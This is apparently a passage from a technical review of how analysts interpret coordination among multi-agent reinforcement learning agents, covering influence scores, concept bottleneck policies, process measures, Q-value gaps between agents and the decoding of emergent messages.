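The influence measure can miss coordination that people can easily see. In one of the alternatives, Grupen trained pursuers that couldn't observe each other, and each learned always to approach the evader from its own angle. These fixed roles are a form of coordination, and they are obvious in a plot of the pursuers' positions at the moment of capture. But the pursuers scored low on influence because none of them reacted to the others. The roles were also too rigid to work once the pursuers became much slower than the evader.

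The measure can also indicate influence where there is none. Pursuers in another group ran straight at the evader and ignored each other, yet the group's score rose slightly at low speeds. Grupen calls this "phantom coordination". It probably occurred because all the pursuers were reacting to the same evader, so one pursuer's move carried information about where the others would go next. The shared default of moving right had a similar effect on the predators that Atif and colleagues studied.

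Plots of positions and influence scores describe how a group of pursuers works together, but they do little to help predict one pursuer's next move and do not help explain its neural network.

### Policies that pass through named concepts

To get closer to an explanation, Grupen changed the network itself. In a concept bottleneck policy, the network first estimates a list of facts that people can understand, such as the partner's position or whether the partner is carrying soup. It then chooses an action using only those estimates. Training minimises

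$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ is the error in the estimated facts and $\lambda$ sets how much that error matters.

An analyst can then replace one estimate with a fixed value and measure how much reward the team loses. Grupen did this with pairs of agents that cook and deliver tomato soup. The kitchen had ingredients and pots on both sides, so each agent could work alone. Some pairs divided the work, with one agent carrying tomatoes and the other carrying dishes. When Grupen replaced all of these agents' estimates about their partners, their reward collapsed. The same change had almost no effect on another pair, in which each agent cooked on its own side. All of these pairs make soup, so an analyst couldn't tell from reward alone which ones cooperate.

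Replacing the estimates one at a time showed that the coordinating agents relied almost entirely on which way their partner was facing. Grupen checked that the result wasn't caused by feeding the network unusual values, then trained new agents without that concept. The new agents relied mainly on whether their partner was carrying soup. A person watching the kitchen could easily describe the division of labour, but would probably not guess that it depended on which way an agent was facing.

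The same tool can reveal an agent that contributes nothing, because the team earns just as much reward when that agent's estimates about itself are wrong. The tool also revealed agents' roles in a game of capture the flag. One member of the red team was affected only by changes to its estimates about its team's flag and one attacker, so it was apparently the defender. Its teammate used information about both flags and both opponents, which fits an attacker.

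Grupen also draws graphs of how these changes are related. In a simple example, two agents each pull one of two levers, and if both choose correctly, agent 1 picks one of two doors. Agent 1 earns 1 for the right lever and 1 for the right door. If agent 1 has to guess the door, its expected reward falls from 2 to 1.5. It also falls to 1.5 if agent 2 has to guess its lever, because the pair then reaches the doors only half the time. The graph links the two changes because their effects are similar. A link suggests that one agent depends on another, but two changes can also have similar effects by coincidence.

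Concept bottlenecks identify which facts an action depends on, but this explains only part of the computation, because ordinary neural networks still compute those facts and choose the action from them. The designer also has to choose the facts in advance. If agents coordinate through something that isn't on the list, the numerical value of a listed concept may encode that information, making the concept's label misleading. Researchers call this problem leakage.

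Training also requires correct values for each concept, including facts about the partner that an agent may not be able to observe. Grupen describes the training as fully decentralised, since each agent runs its own PPO, but these values would count as central information under Amato's broad definition. The method is therefore less suitable for robots from two firms that share nothing.

### Equal rewards from different behaviour

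An analyst can compute process measures without access to the network, by counting events that matter for coordination, such as two agents choosing the same job. *Coordination Matters* proposes four kinds of measure: interference between agents, completion of joint tasks, division of labour, and wasted effort.

The researchers built a test in which agents choose jobs on a map. If several agents choose the same job, the closest one gets it and the others lose a turn. They compared up to nine learning methods in each of nine versions of the test, which gave 276 pairs of methods. In 121 of these pairs, average returns differed by at most 1%. But in 38 of the 121, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns per decision as the other's, and in nine pairs the number of lost turns or contested jobs differed by a factor of at least five.

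The following examples come from that test and from two older benchmarks:

| Task | Method | Outcome | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 100 jobs, 5 agents | Independent Q-learning | Return of 6,106 | 0.154 lost turns per decision |
| | MAA2C (central critic) | Return of 6,090 | 0.017 lost turns per decision |
| Foraging, 2 agents | Independent Q-learning | Return of 0.994 | 19% of attempts to lift food fail |
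| | MAPPO (central critic) | Return of 0.984 | 53% of attempts to lift food fail |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | IPPO | 2.7 deliveries | 2.3% of forward moves blocked |
| | MAPPO (central critic) | 0.12 deliveries | 0.16% of forward moves blocked |

Independent Q-learners had far more conflicts when choosing jobs, but made fewer failed attempts when foraging. No training approach was best on every measure. Penalising agents for choosing the same job reduced conflicts by 4–22%, depending on the method, but changed the return on the original task by less than 0.4%, so this effect was also barely visible in the reward.

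The warehouse results show why an analyst needs several measures. MAPPO's robots delivered almost nothing, but they were rarely blocked, which on its own would suggest good coordination. The low number of deliveries isn't good evidence against central critics, because the researchers didn't tune MAPPO for the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues found that, after tuning, MAPPO did better than IPPO in the same kind of warehouse.

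MAPPO and IPPO have exactly the same average returns and the same conflict rates in seven of the nine job-choosing tests. This is probably because every agent can observe the full state, as in the football simulator that Yu and colleagues used. Those seven tests therefore can't show whether a central critic changes how agents coordinate.

An engineer can use process measures to see that two teams with equal returns work differently, but not to predict which job a given agent will choose next.

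### When agents expect different rewards

Separate learners offer one source of information that a shared critic can remove. If each agent has its own estimate of the team's future reward, an engineer can check whether the estimates agree. Gross and colleagues take each agent's highest Q-value in a state and add up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_a Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_a Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|$$

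If one agent expects a reward of 100 and the other 20, then $D(s)=80$. A "Q-value gap" occurs when $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 10% of starting states had a gap. They then tested whether agents did worse from those states, counting an episode as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% under random testing.

They tested agents that share one network and agents with separate networks. In the landmark task, agents have to spread out to cover several landmarks without colliding. The table shows how often episodes failed:

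| Task | Shared network: all starts | Shared network: starts with a gap | Separate networks: all starts | Separate networks: starts with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener | 5.0% | 10.9% | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| Landmarks, 2 agents | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 8.5% |
| Landmarks, 3 agents | 5.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| Landmarks, 4 agents | 5.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Landmarks, 5 agents | 5.0% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
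| Landmarks, 6 agents | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| Collecting coins | 8.6% | 13.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Knight and wizard against zombies | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

With separate networks, a gap made failure significantly more likely in six of the eight tasks. With a shared network, failure after a gap was significantly more likely in four tasks and significantly less likely in one. Combining the gap with a search for difficult starting positions worked even better in some tasks. With separate networks, 22.7% of the speaker and listener episodes chosen this way failed.

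The difference was clearer during an episode. With separate networks and two agents covering landmarks, a gap appeared at some point in 82% of failed episodes and 38% of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 26% and 25%, so a gap during the episode did not help distinguish failed episodes from the others. Estimates from a shared network can differ only because the agents observe different things, while separate networks can also differ in what they have learned.

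The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the shared networks trained for 100 million steps and the separate ones for 100,000. This difference matters because partly trained shared networks sometimes had fewer failures after a gap than from random starts.

Even with separate networks, most warnings are false alarms. Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of the two-agent landmark task, of which 291 failed. A gap appeared in 238 of the failed episodes, but also in about 1,770 successful ones, so about 12% of the episodes with a gap failed. Gaps are useful for deciding which cases to test first, but an engineer wouldn't want to stop the robots every time one appeared.

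### Why a shared critic hides disagreement

If MAPPO's critic receives the same global input for every agent, it returns the same number for each of them. The gap between the agents' expectations is then always zero, whether or not they are about to collide. COMA has a single critic, so it also provides no separate expectations to compare.

Gross and colleagues say that sharing the critic's parameters makes disagreement zero by construction. This is true only if the critic also receives identical inputs, so the estimates could differ in the version of MAPPO that tailors the input to each agent. For MADDPG's separate critics, Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the values for the same joint action, but haven't tested this.

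An engineer who prefers centralised training could still recover something like the signal. To do this, each agent could learn a separate value estimate after training by observing how the finished policies perform. Gross and colleagues mention a similar option for agents whose values are hidden, but consider it impractical because of the added complexity.

A gap between agents' value estimates also doesn't show that their plans are incompatible. If robot A's sensor detects an obstacle that robot B can't observe, A should expect less reward than B even when the two are coordinating well. Conversely, agents with incompatible plans can have the same value estimates. Two robots that face each other in one lane may both expect a reward of 10 because each expects the other to change lanes, so neither moves.

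Gross and colleagues acknowledge that low reward doesn't prove poor coordination. With two agents and separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failed landmark episodes and 22% of the others, so failure and collisions are related but far from the same. The gap between agents' expectations predicts trouble better than chance in many tasks, but it doesn't predict what any agent will do, and the only explanation it offers is that the expectations differ.

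### Decoding messages learned while foraging

Messages seem easier to interpret than movements because their purpose is to carry information. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs of agents on a 5 × 5 grid with two items. Each agent knew the score of only one item, and both had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent sent one of four symbols with no built-in meaning. Each agent ran PPO independently, with its own network and table of symbols and no shared critic.

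Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to find out what the symbols meant. They trained it on 3,500 message sequences, each paired with the items' true scores and positions, and tested it on 1,500 others. It identified scores and positions more often than chance. In a second game, agents had to pick up items in the order in which they had appeared, and could communicate only when next to each other. In that game, the classifier could also recover when an item had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about past events that the receiver might not have observed.

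Decoding shows what a message contains, but not whether the receiver uses it. As a further test, the researchers trained agents without messages. When both items had high scores, so that neither agent could easily guess which was better, pairs with messages succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 60% for pairs without messages that could observe each other and 40% for those that couldn't. Communication helped, but agents could get some of the same information by watching their partner move. To establish what a particular sequence means, a researcher would have to replace it with another and check whether the receiver goes to a different item.

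Agents that send the same symbols may also not share a language. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues tested two agents that had trained only with each other:

| Training | Success with partner | Success with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents, also paired with copies of themselves | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents in changing pairs | 97.7% | 94.4% |

In the first case, each agent could interpret its partner's messages but not its own, so an analyst would have to work out two codes to follow one conversation. With three agents, each has to interpret messages from two partners and send messages that both can interpret, which favours a common code.

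A larger group can still develop dialects. In a ring of 15 agents that trained only with their neighbours and with copies of themselves, pairs that were further apart used less similar messages and were less successful. A dictionary that works for one pair may therefore fail for agents elsewhere in the ring.

The study describes what the agents communicate about. Someone who decodes a message as "the item in the top left has a high score" can guess where the receiver will go. The study doesn't explain how either network produces or interprets the symbols.

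### Are self-organised conventions easier to understand?

Supporters of self-organised conventions can point out that these conventions are visible in agents' behaviour. A convention works only if agents can respond to what the others do, so an observer who sees the same behaviour has a good chance of finding the pattern. The observer can then summarise it as a proportion, such as how many of the robots keep right, or as a graph of who yields to whom. By contrast, the values inside a central critic have no obvious meaning to people who share a corridor with the robots.

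But this compares the behaviour of separate learners with the network of centrally trained agents, whose behaviour can also be observed. Pal and colleagues, for example, could still work out which signal their centrally trained cars treated as a red light. A shared network may even be easier to explain, because there is only one to examine. Twenty-four agents with separate networks could all keep right for different reasons, and an explanation of one might not apply to the rest. The clearest advantage of separate learners is that their value estimates can disagree, but this comes from keeping the estimates separate and doesn't depend on the agents forming a convention.

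The main objection is that these conventions are arbitrary. An engineer can often guess why a useful behaviour exists, but cannot work out from the task whether robots will keep left or right. This matters little for a choice between two options, because a minute of watching settles it. It matters much more for a language, where people have to learn every symbol separately, or for a signal nobody would think to look for, such as the direction a cook is facing.

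The conclusion can also depend on which measure the analyst chooses. Judged only by blocked moves, the idle warehouse robots would look well coordinated. An influence score would miss the coordination between pursuers with fixed roles and could attribute some to the pursuers that ignored each other. *Coordination Matters* concedes that choosing measures for a new task requires the researcher's judgement. It would help to run the same measure on agents known to ignore each other, and to change one agent's behaviour on purpose to see whether the others respond.

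The evidence so far doesn't support the general claim that self-organised conventions are easier to understand. Simple self-organised conventions are easy to describe, but so are simple conventions from centralised training, and rules written by people are easier still. To test the claim fairly, researchers could train some robots with separate networks and others with a shared one, let volunteers watch both groups for the same time, and then ask the volunteers to predict what a robot will do when it meets an obstacle, a stranger or someone walking on the wrong side.
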